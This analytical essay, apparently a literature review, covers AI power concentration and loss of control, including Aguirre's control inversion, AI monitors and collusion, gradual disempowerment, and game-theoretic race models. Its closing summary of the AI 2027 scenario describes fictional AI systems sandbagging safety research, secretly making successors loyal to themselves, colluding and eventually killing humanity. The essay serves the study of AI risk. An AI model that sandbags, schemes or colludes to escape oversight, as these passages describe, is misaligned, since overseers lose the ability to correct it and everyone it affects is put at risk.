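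The moral stakes also depend on who is in charge. The same essay argues that AI loyal to a person has fewer options than AI with an alien goal. The principal has to stay alive, and usually has a family and some moral limits, so the AI can't kill everyone. But it can use the principal's money and authority, which AI acting alone would lack. Davidson's reasons also depend on who is in charge, but they suggest that a human takeover might be worse.

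Ngo does not deny that threats vary with the people and organisations involved. Misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from the same AI throughout a major military. But Ngo argues that safety workers usually do not need to know who leads inside the coalition. That is reasonable advice for detecting a plot, when the leader may be impossible to identify, but poor advice for deciding how to respond to one. The best reason to keep the idea is that leadership can change. A coalition that starts with a human in charge could end with AI in charge, and the change might not happen on any particular day.

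### Control Inversion

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, thinks such a change would be close to inevitable with superintelligence. In the executive summary of his earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he lists power concentration and loss of control as separate dangers of the same AI race. A handful of giant companies could absorb much of the economy and perhaps take over governments, and the AI they built could escape everyone's control. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he explains why the companies' power might not last.

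Aguirre says meaningful human control of AI has five properties:

- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- **Goal modification:** they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- **Behavioural boundaries:** they can set limits that it will not cross.
- **Decision override:** they can reverse its decisions.
- **Emergency shutdown:** they can turn it off.

A ruler might have some of these without the others. For instance, the leader in Finnveden's case can override small decisions but can't shut the system down.

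Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not keep this kind of control over superintelligence. First, control would set people against a system that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, companies develop AI amid races and economic pressure to delegate work to it, which discourage strong controls, and AI systems might also spread by themselves.

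Aguirre illustrates the second argument with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work. Jack Clark of Anthropic finds this quite persuasive, and in his newsletter he treats the staff's good intentions as the important feature of the story (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). The staff can't wait weeks for each answer, so they find ways to work around the executive and gradually transfer decisions to themselves.

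Aguirre draws the same distinction between good intentions and control in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, comparing aligned AI to parents, who can keep a child safe even though the child does not control them. A dictator with perfectly benevolent AI might be in the child's position. Dictatorship could make the problem worse, because every important decision would have to pass through one slow human mind.

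Aguirre concludes that AI gives people power while it remains a tool but takes power from them as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. In his view, whoever built superintelligence first "would not control or possess it for long if at all". If so, no human would win the race for a decisive lead, and any extreme concentration of power would be brief and end in loss of control.

The example of the slow executive doesn't quite establish this. Shareholders control companies whose daily business they barely follow, because they can vote to replace the directors, and courts will enforce the vote. Slow people can therefore control fast organisations if somebody else will enforce their decisions. A ruler who has replaced judges, police and soldiers with AI would have nobody else to enforce decisions, so the example is more convincing for dictators than for ordinary owners. Aguirre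 concedes that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers expanded its abilities gradually and very carefully, and proved mathematically that each system met its specification. But that would require them to reverse almost all their current priorities.

### Bounded misalignment

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful about current AI systems. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published in July 2026, he says their misalignment appears to be *bounded*, meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is usually related to that task. The model might follow the letter of its instructions but miss their purpose, or break an obvious rule in order to finish. Current models mostly do not pretend to do a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal.

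If that is right, AI systems can watch one another. A system that is trying to write software and a system that is trying to find faults in the software have no common secret goal, so they have no reason to conspire. Developers don't need to restrict themselves to weak monitors either, because a stronger model is no less trustworthy than a weaker one. Adding monitors then makes detection more likely. If each of three monitors independently catches 70 percent of serious failures, together they catch:

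1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

If all the monitors colluded with the system they were supposed to watch, three would be as useless as one. Real monitors probably fall somewhere between full collusion and full independence, since copies of the same model may miss the same things even if they aren't colluding.

Bounded misalignment directly answers Aguirre's claim that control sets people against the AI. It also helps with speed, because AI monitors can keep up with other AI systems. But it doesn't fully answer the argument about the slow executive, because people would still depend on the monitors' reports and have to decide whether to believe them.

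Barak doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or claim that it will continue as AI becomes more capable. One reason for hope is that current models can already carry out long plans but have so far shown no obvious scheming. Barak cites an OpenAI model that disproved a famous 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary. Some people suspect that models already scheme too well for anyone to notice, and Barak accepts that testing for this is difficult and will become harder.

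Even bounded failures could do great harm when AI systems build their own successors. Barak imagines a continuous series of models in which each generation helps align the next, and thinks misalignment is more likely to shrink or grow along the series than to stay exactly constant. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, but says this "remains to be seen". Aguirre and Barak can both be right, because Aguirre is writing about superintelligence and Barak about current models. They disagree mainly about whether AI monitors will stay trustworthy long enough to help control much more capable systems.

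Trustworthy AI monitors would also help coup leaders. The general who couldn't ask 200 engineers to search the logs, because one of them might call a journalist, could ask 200 AI systems instead. Bounded misalignment would therefore solve much of the problem Finnveden describes and make it more feasible to concentrate power without losing control. Barak himself warns about government AI that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to go after political opponents.

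### Control at several levels

So far, the ruler has either controlled the AI or lost control of it. Chin and colleagues offer a finer description. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals, which would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. Anyone who wants to be in control has to meet four conditions:

- They can choose goals and change them.
- They can find out what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision.
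- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system that they use have sufficiently compatible goals.

A change that gives one body more control can make another lose it. Suppose an interior minister replaces the ministry's statisticians with an AI system that takes instructions only from the minister. The system works perfectly for the minister, who now gets accurate crime figures every hour and can redirect police patrols at once. But the parliamentary committee that used to question the statisticians now receives only the system's summaries and has no other way to find out what is happening.

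The minister, the committee and the citizens could also all lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention fake AI-generated evidence swamping courts and fake papers swamping research journals. In the same way, millions of invented crime reports might reach the ministry faster than its AI could sort the true from the false. The minister would send patrols to the wrong places, the committee would investigate events that never happened, and citizens would get no help when they called.

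Whether a ruler has control also depends on the goal. A dictator might be unable to correct the AI that manages the country's hospitals and still be able to stay in office, or might direct every patrol successfully while the secret police's AI prepares for a different ruler. This helps explain how power concentration and loss of control could exist together, but many such combinations would be fairly mild, because losing control of something minor need not lead to losing control of anything important.

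### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without a coup, a secret loyalty or a superintelligence that outwits anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. People also have some deliberate influence over these systems through voting and consumer choice, but Kulveit and colleagues consider the dependence more important, although it is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived without it.

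In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If AI does the work, by default people lose their wages, and then much of their influence as consumers. Governments that depend on taxes from AI companies have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, much like states that depend on oil revenue. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, and so affects what they want and believe.

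Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to repair a failing economy can shift the problem to the relationship between the state and its citizens. If the state supports millions of people who have lost their jobs, they depend on it for their income, and it no longer depends on their taxes. Each AI system may do what its operator asks throughout this process, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

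*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more confident about politics and points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but worry that politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until citizens and even politicians had little influence over important decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios, and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is questionable, because people who are losing their jobs but can still vote might well interrupt that progress.

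### Whether the owners would keep control

Gradual disempowerment could begin as power concentration. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent imagines people handing more and more decisions to tools from the top two AI companies. Users become worse at thinking for themselves, and the companies' owners gain influence. The owners might then seem to be the only people left with any control.

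*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* denies that owning the machines would guarantee humanity a living from the profits of AI's work. Some people expect ownership to protect humanity this way, and the paper describes that outcome as possible and perhaps the best from a purely human point of view.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, fears that the owners of AI could end up as the useless heads of an economy they don't understand. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he compared them to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. He also compared them to kings, who once had absolute power but many of whose successors became figureheads.

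The comparison with the aristocracy is rather weak, because AI's owners would own the new source of wealth, while most aristocrats did not own the factories. The comparison with kings is closer, but kings lost power to ministers and parliaments that had interests of their own, and obedient AI might have none. Duvenaud admits to having no "slam-dunk story" that rules out people collecting a small share of the profits forever. Even then, they could have a secure income but very little say in what the economy produced.

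Chinese history suggests how a ruler can lose control without losing the throne. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that emperors kept the right to decide while power moved to the officials who controlled what the emperors knew. In a story from the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, the emperor could not expect anyone to contradict the chancellor. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers and gained power by deciding which reports the emperor saw first.

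AI systems that summarise evidence and draft decisions could gain the same kind of influence without seeking it. Niu notes that models trained on people's approval may learn to tell users what they want to hear. A busy ruler also finds it easier to approve a polished draft than to check the records behind it.

Niu looks for signs of this in data from many countries between 2016 and 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital governments tended to have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI industries. Niu suggests that such governments may handle failures internally, out of public view. But they may simply have fewer failures, so the result is weak evidence that rulers are losing control of their AI.

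Owners would be in the greatest danger of losing control if they still had competitors. According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies that insist on strict human oversight will probably fall behind companies that let AI decide. Rival owners might therefore all give up control that each would have preferred to keep. A ruler who had eliminated every rival could work slowly and check the records, but would still need someone other than the AI to confirm that they were accurate.

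## How a race could produce both: the argument and the mathematical models

Several writers argue that a race to build advanced AI could lead to both power concentration and loss of control. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races.

### The chain from a race to both risks

In the usual version of the argument, political leaders and investors come to believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will gain a decisive lead, so they spend enormous sums on compute. Few organisations can afford this, so only a handful of contenders remain, and each cuts short its safety work to avoid falling behind. One of them deploys a system that is extremely powerful but flawed. Its owners gain power over everyone else, and later discover that they can't control the system.

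| Step | What it assumes | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a decisive lead | Leaders think that coming second would be a disaster. | Leaders expect AI to spread gradually, so a late start costs little. |
| Spending on compute | More compute reliably buys better AI. | Cheaper methods let small organisations compete. |
| Fewer contenders | Only the biggest spenders can build the best AI. | Rivals steal the leader's models or learn from published research. |
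| Less time for safety | Safety work slows a developer down. | One developer gets far enough ahead to wait, or all of them slow down together. |
| Deployment of a flawed system | Testing misses the flaws, or the developer deploys the system anyway. | Alignment turns out to be easy, or the flaws show early. |

If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance of all five happening would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

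Leaders can act on the belief in a decisive lead even if that belief is false. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

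It also matters how much leaders think they would lose by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or pause. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. A winner that paused always avoids catastrophe, while a winner that raced avoids it 85 percent of the time. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that each country has an even chance of winning if both pause, and that a country racing alone would win 80 percent of the time. Its expected payoffs are then:

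both pause: 1 − 0.5*W*

race alone: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (1 − *W*) = 0.88 − 0.2*W*

A government gains by racing alone only if *W* is greater than 0.4. It therefore has no reason to break the pause if it thinks coming second would mean losing a tenth of the prize, but it does if it thinks it would lose everything.

The argument that a race could produce both risks needs a period in which few developers remain and none has a comfortable lead. On its own, a drop in the number of developers should leave more time for safety, if a sole developer can be careful. A developer that pulled far ahead early might therefore gain enormous power without being careless. Dozens of evenly matched developers might all be careless, but none would gain power over the rest.

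### How a lead of months could become decisive

Cotra notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is fairly slow, but in an intelligence explosion it becomes a much bigger lead in capability.

A simulated example in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how this could happen. It begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but on Gan's scale of capability, AI is only about halfway there after 15. If two companies follow this path three months apart, then by Gan's formula the leader is about 4 percent of the scale ahead when its rival starts, and about half the scale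 ahead when it finishes, even though its lead is still three months. The scale is artificial, and half of it doesn't correspond to any particular military advantage.

Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use such an advantage. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would then depend on a system that might be loyal to the company's chief executive. If the company were Anthropic, which makes Claude, Cotra writes that we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". Or the company could keep its best AI for itself and use it to design weapons that threatened even the American military.

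The lead might never grow so large, even if AI greatly speeds up research. Rivals could steal the leader's models, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A government might also step in. One commenter on Cotra's essay thought the state would more likely take over AI companies, at least partly, which would give the power to the president and their officials.

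Governments could also try to keep several AI companies at about the same level. Cotra considers this but warns that a tighter race leaves less time to work on alignment and control. Equality between countries would not guarantee safety either. If misaligned AI ran both the American and the Chinese armed forces, the two countries' systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

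### The same assumptions make a race attractive and dangerous

The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that anyone who holds them should fear a race.

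One danger is war. If China expected American superintelligence to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this risk if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race against it. Secrecy is unlikely to work, because a project of this size needs huge data centres that other countries can see. China might also hold back because it thought it could win the race, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

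Theft is a further difficulty, because China can keep up if it can steal American models and has more reason to use force if it can't. Katzke and Futerman think that no AI project could be perfectly secure, and Soviet spies obtained important information from the Manhattan Project.

The argument about loss of control is more important for a joint scenario. AI that could defeat the world's armed forces would be a disaster if it escaped control, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also be more likely to escape than weaker AI. Gradual progress would let other countries catch up or intervene, so a decisive lead probably requires extremely rapid progress. That speed also makes the AI harder to control, because methods that work on one system may fail on a much more capable one, and there would be very little time to develop new ones.

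Even if the United States kept control of the AI, a single company, project leader or part of the security services might command it. Whoever did would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. The race would also have led them to build the system quickly and in secret, without any public say in how it should work.

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and power concentration as successive barriers that a country would have to get past. On their account, extreme concentration becomes the main problem only for a country that has kept control of its AI. The argument therefore shows that a race makes each risk more likely, but not that both would happen in the same scenario. Both could happen if the winners controlled their first superintelligent systems and then lost control of later ones.

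A common cause can nevertheless undermine the claim that each risk makes the other less likely. Say there is a 50 percent chance of a race. With a race, power concentration and loss of control each have a probability of 40 percent, and without one, 5 percent. If neither affects the other once it is settled whether there is a race, the chance of both is:

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.081

Overall, each risk has a probability of 22.5 percent. If they were unrelated, both would occur only about 5 percent of the time. In this example, both occur about 8 percent of the time because a race makes each more likely. The claim could still be true if, during a race, each risk made the other much less likely. With these numbers, the chance of both in a race would have to fall from 16 percent to below about 10 percent.

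### The case for racing

People who want their country to race fear that a rival will win otherwise. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that rejects this reasoning, summarizes it roughly as *if we don't build it, they will*. Katzke and Futerman show why the reasoning can seem persuasive. In their example, American leaders think they have a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10 percent chance of losing control in a way that threatens everyone's survival. If they don't build it, they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so building superintelligence looks like the smaller risk.

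Katzke and Futerman reply that China's decision depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. They call this a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does. The table gives one country's payoffs in their example, arranged to fit their definition.

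| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, this country expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than one ninth. That is why Katzke and Futerman think countries could keep an agreement without perfect inspections. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute is largely about how well a country would fare if it raced alone and won.

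Rendall and colleagues report an optimistic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A country 12 months ahead could spend six of them on alignment and still finish six months ahead. It could then use its strong position to set up international safety rules. The argument is serious because a country that is barely ahead has no time to spare, and if it paused, a more careless rival might win.

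Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes too much about how other countries and the American government would behave. His argument depends on China letting the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and on the American government caring enough about safety to use its lead to work on it. They quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control because falling behind seemed even worse. A race can also eliminate the lead that would give a country time to be cautious, because rivals who see it trying to pull ahead will speed up too.

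Their paper counts losing the race among the dangers of racing, along with war and loss of control. At most one country can win, and it might not be the one that started the race. A race would also divert money and researchers from safety, make joint safety research harder, and encourage secrecy that prevents public debate. Even cautious developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide what happens to everyone.

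### The model in Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the trade-off between speed and safety into a simple mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

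score = *c* − *s*

Only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

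The value of µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 0.1, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting safety slightly, but if µ is 10, cutting safety hardly helps. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B has 0.5. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

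If neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own, both choose the same safety level. A team that cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε, would increase its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

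*s* = µ/(*en*)

Both teams therefore choose a safety level of 0.5. Team A wins by 0.3 to 0, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones because they have more ground to make up. A team with capability *c* chooses:

*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

Team A chooses 0.4 and Team B chooses 0.25. Team A wins by 0.4 to 0.25, but the risk of disaster is now 60 percent.

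If both teams know everything, Team A only needs to be unsafe enough to discourage Team B from overtaking it. Call the difference between their capabilities Δ. To win, Team B would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is Team A's safety, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets Team A win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when:

*s* = Δ/*e*

Team A chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises to 70 percent. (In all three cases, a result above 1 means complete safety.)

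The last formula partly supports Aschenbrenner. If Team A were only 0.05 ahead, the risk would be 95 percent, but with a lead as large as the enmity between the teams, it could choose complete safety. But lower enmity would also reduce the risk. If the enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, the original lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall from 70 to 40 percent.

### How teams, enmity and information change the risk

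The figures for Teams A and B describe a single race. The table gives the average risk of disaster over many races with µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

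Reducing enmity and having fewer teams both help in every case. If every team knows all the capabilities, the number of teams matters only because the gap between the best two is usually smaller when there are more teams. Two evenly matched teams are therefore more dangerous than five with a clear leader. The average gap is µ/(*n* + 1), which is 0.33µ with two teams and 0.17µ with five.

Adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks, and five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. If the teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams raises the risk from about 10 to 22 percent.

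Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can be harmful. In their model, teams are always safest when none of them knows anything about capabilities. Knowing every team's capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own. In the table, two moderately hostile teams are safer if they know both capabilities than if each knows only its own, because they often discover that one of them is too far behind to compete.

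### One winner whose AI may fail

The model always has exactly one winner, and any disaster comes from the winner's own AI. One team can therefore gain the most powerful AI in the world and then have it cause a disaster, so a joint scenario is possible by construction. This isn't evidence that joint scenarios are likely, since Armstrong and colleagues assume from the start that the first AI will be enormously powerful.

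They also leave no time between victory and disaster. If the AI fails as soon as the team switches it on, the team never has power over anyone, and the result is loss of control alone. If the team rules for ten years before the AI fails, the result is both power concentration and loss of control. In the model, every team gets a payoff of 0 in either case.

A winner whose AI works gets a payoff of 1, even if it uses the AI to abolish elections. The model assigns no payoff to the public. Power concentration enters the model only through enmity, because a team that expects its rival to become a tyrant will think the rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster. This fear of human takeover can contribute to loss of control, even if nobody ever takes over. When two teams know nothing about capabilities and µ = 1, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 0 to 50 percent.

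### Luck and mutual restraint

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because cutting safety then improves a state's chance of winning much more.

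Luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than only their own, unless small leads are very decisive. They illustrate this with the American and Soviet race to build long-range missiles. Soviet boasts in the late 1950s helped convince the United States that it was far behind, and it hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Accurate information might have made the race less urgent.

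Another of their changes, relevant to joint scenarios, is to assume that the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. The leader might have perfectly reliable AI and still suffer a disaster caused by its rival.

Developers may also be able to restrain one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which choose only once. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

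If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the two that Fudenberg and Koh compare is for them to slow down and let safety keep up. In between, either outcome is stable, and much depends on what each firm expects of the other. In a simple case with a constant risk, racing is worse for both firms than keeping pace with safety if the yearly risk is greater than:

(1 − *g*) × *growth*

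Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and *growth* is the yearly growth in profits if both firms race side by side. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year, the threshold is a yearly risk of 10 percent. Above that level, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but each still has to trust the other to do so.

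*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game with a similar pattern. If the players choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely, both choose unsafe development when the risk of disaster is below about 52 percent and safe development when it is above about 92 percent. Between those figures, either outcome is stable. When people played a version of the game, those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often.

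Information has a different effect when firms can respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their progress, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a lead before its rival notices. Openness can therefore prevent a race, although once a race has started, two contenders may learn from it that they are dangerously close. Restraint also requires firms to recognise the danger. If they underestimate the risk of AI, they may race when slowing down would be in their own interest.

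### The number of developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed and the risk of disaster both rise with the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm dropping out would still suffer from a disaster caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

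Gan estimates how strong these pressures could be. In the simulated example, all developers face the same danger, but each also wants to win a commercial prize.

| Arrangement | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two developers race | 53% |
| Three developers race | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 81% |
| One of three developers slows to the jointly best speed | 57% |
| A common rule makes all three slow to that speed | 6% |

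In the three-way race, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough because it only has to make up for the lost time. A racing developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the requirement to 0.0075, and the chance to win the prize adds another 0.075. This is why one developer's restraint achieves so much less than a rule for everyone.

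The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, adjusting the model so that a three-way race would match it. If the model starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces the risk to about 4 percent. Slowing down together still reduces the risk a lot, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the starting risk, which nobody knows.

In these models, having fewer developers reduces the risk of losing control. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can sometimes be beneficial for this reason. But mergers would also leave fewer people in charge of advanced AI, and the models include no penalty for that. They therefore partly support the argument that a sole developer is free to be careful, but they don't show that people would be better off under one.

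### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each developer or state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out the possibility that a chief executive uses the winning AI against the company's own board, or that a president uses it against the courts. The models with a single winner can therefore show who gets the AI, but not whether anyone can still limit how the winner uses it.

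The models also mostly leave out theft, sabotage and war, although these could decide the race or end it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is far behind gives up. A real government facing permanent domination might instead attack, or gamble on dangerous AI of its own. A big lead may therefore make the rival more desperate even if it makes the leader more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a wider gap reduces the risk if the rivals are only mildly hostile but increases it if they are very hostile.

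Another omission is what happens after someone wins. Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts, for example because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. But a ruler who depended on AI would have to keep control of one generation of systems after another. If the chance of losing control were just 1 percent a year, the chance of losing it within 50 years would be:

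1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

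## What written scenarios and simulation games show

Written scenarios can fill gaps in the mathematical race models by describing events month by month. Simulation games do something similar, but players make the decisions.

### AI 2027: the road to a vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it races against other American developers and DeepCent, its main Chinese rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

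At the start of "AI 2027", power is distributed much as it is today. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, its managers control its models, and politicians still run the United States. During 2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research under DeepCent. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 employees and 50 American officials know what it can do. China steals the model in February.

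In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the US company OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI compute by August, and its Chinese rival DeepCent has 10 percent. The president could stop OpenBrain but fears losing to China. Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little to intervene.

In September, OpenBrain starts to lose control of its AI. Its new model, Agent-4, runs as 300,000 copies that think roughly 50 times faster than people, and it handles much of the company's daily work, including computer security. Training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, so Agent-4 treats the company's rules as a nuisance and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. An older model notices that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when engineers add random noise to it, which suggests Agent-4 has been doing that work badly on purpose.

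A whistleblower tells the press. The White House, which worries about OpenBrain's power as well as about misalignment, sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. Its ten voting members have to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. Both risks are present before the story splits into two endings, because a handful of people are making a decision that affects everyone about an AI system they only partly control.

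### The race ending

The committee votes six to four to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November the Chinese leader offers large concessions in return for a pause. The president refuses because America is winning, and the committee gives Agent-5 more freedom. By December, senior politicians and officers are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues say December is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

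In 2028, the people in charge hold power only in name. Agent-5 runs nearly all of OpenBrain's compute. It still asks the authorities to approve major decisions, and they almost always do. American and Chinese generals hand weapons and factories to their AI systems because each side fears the other. In 2029, the two countries sign a peace treaty and replace their AI systems with a joint successor, which the old systems have secretly designed to serve their own interests. In 2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

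Power concentration comes first in this scenario, but it is brief and incomplete. The committee and the president gain enormous influence but lose it to AI before using it to abolish elections or rule by force. Their small number still matters a great deal, because the other ending would have happened if two people had changed their minds. Secrecy also kept out most of the experts who might have persuaded them.

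### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is less capable, but it reasons in English that people can read.

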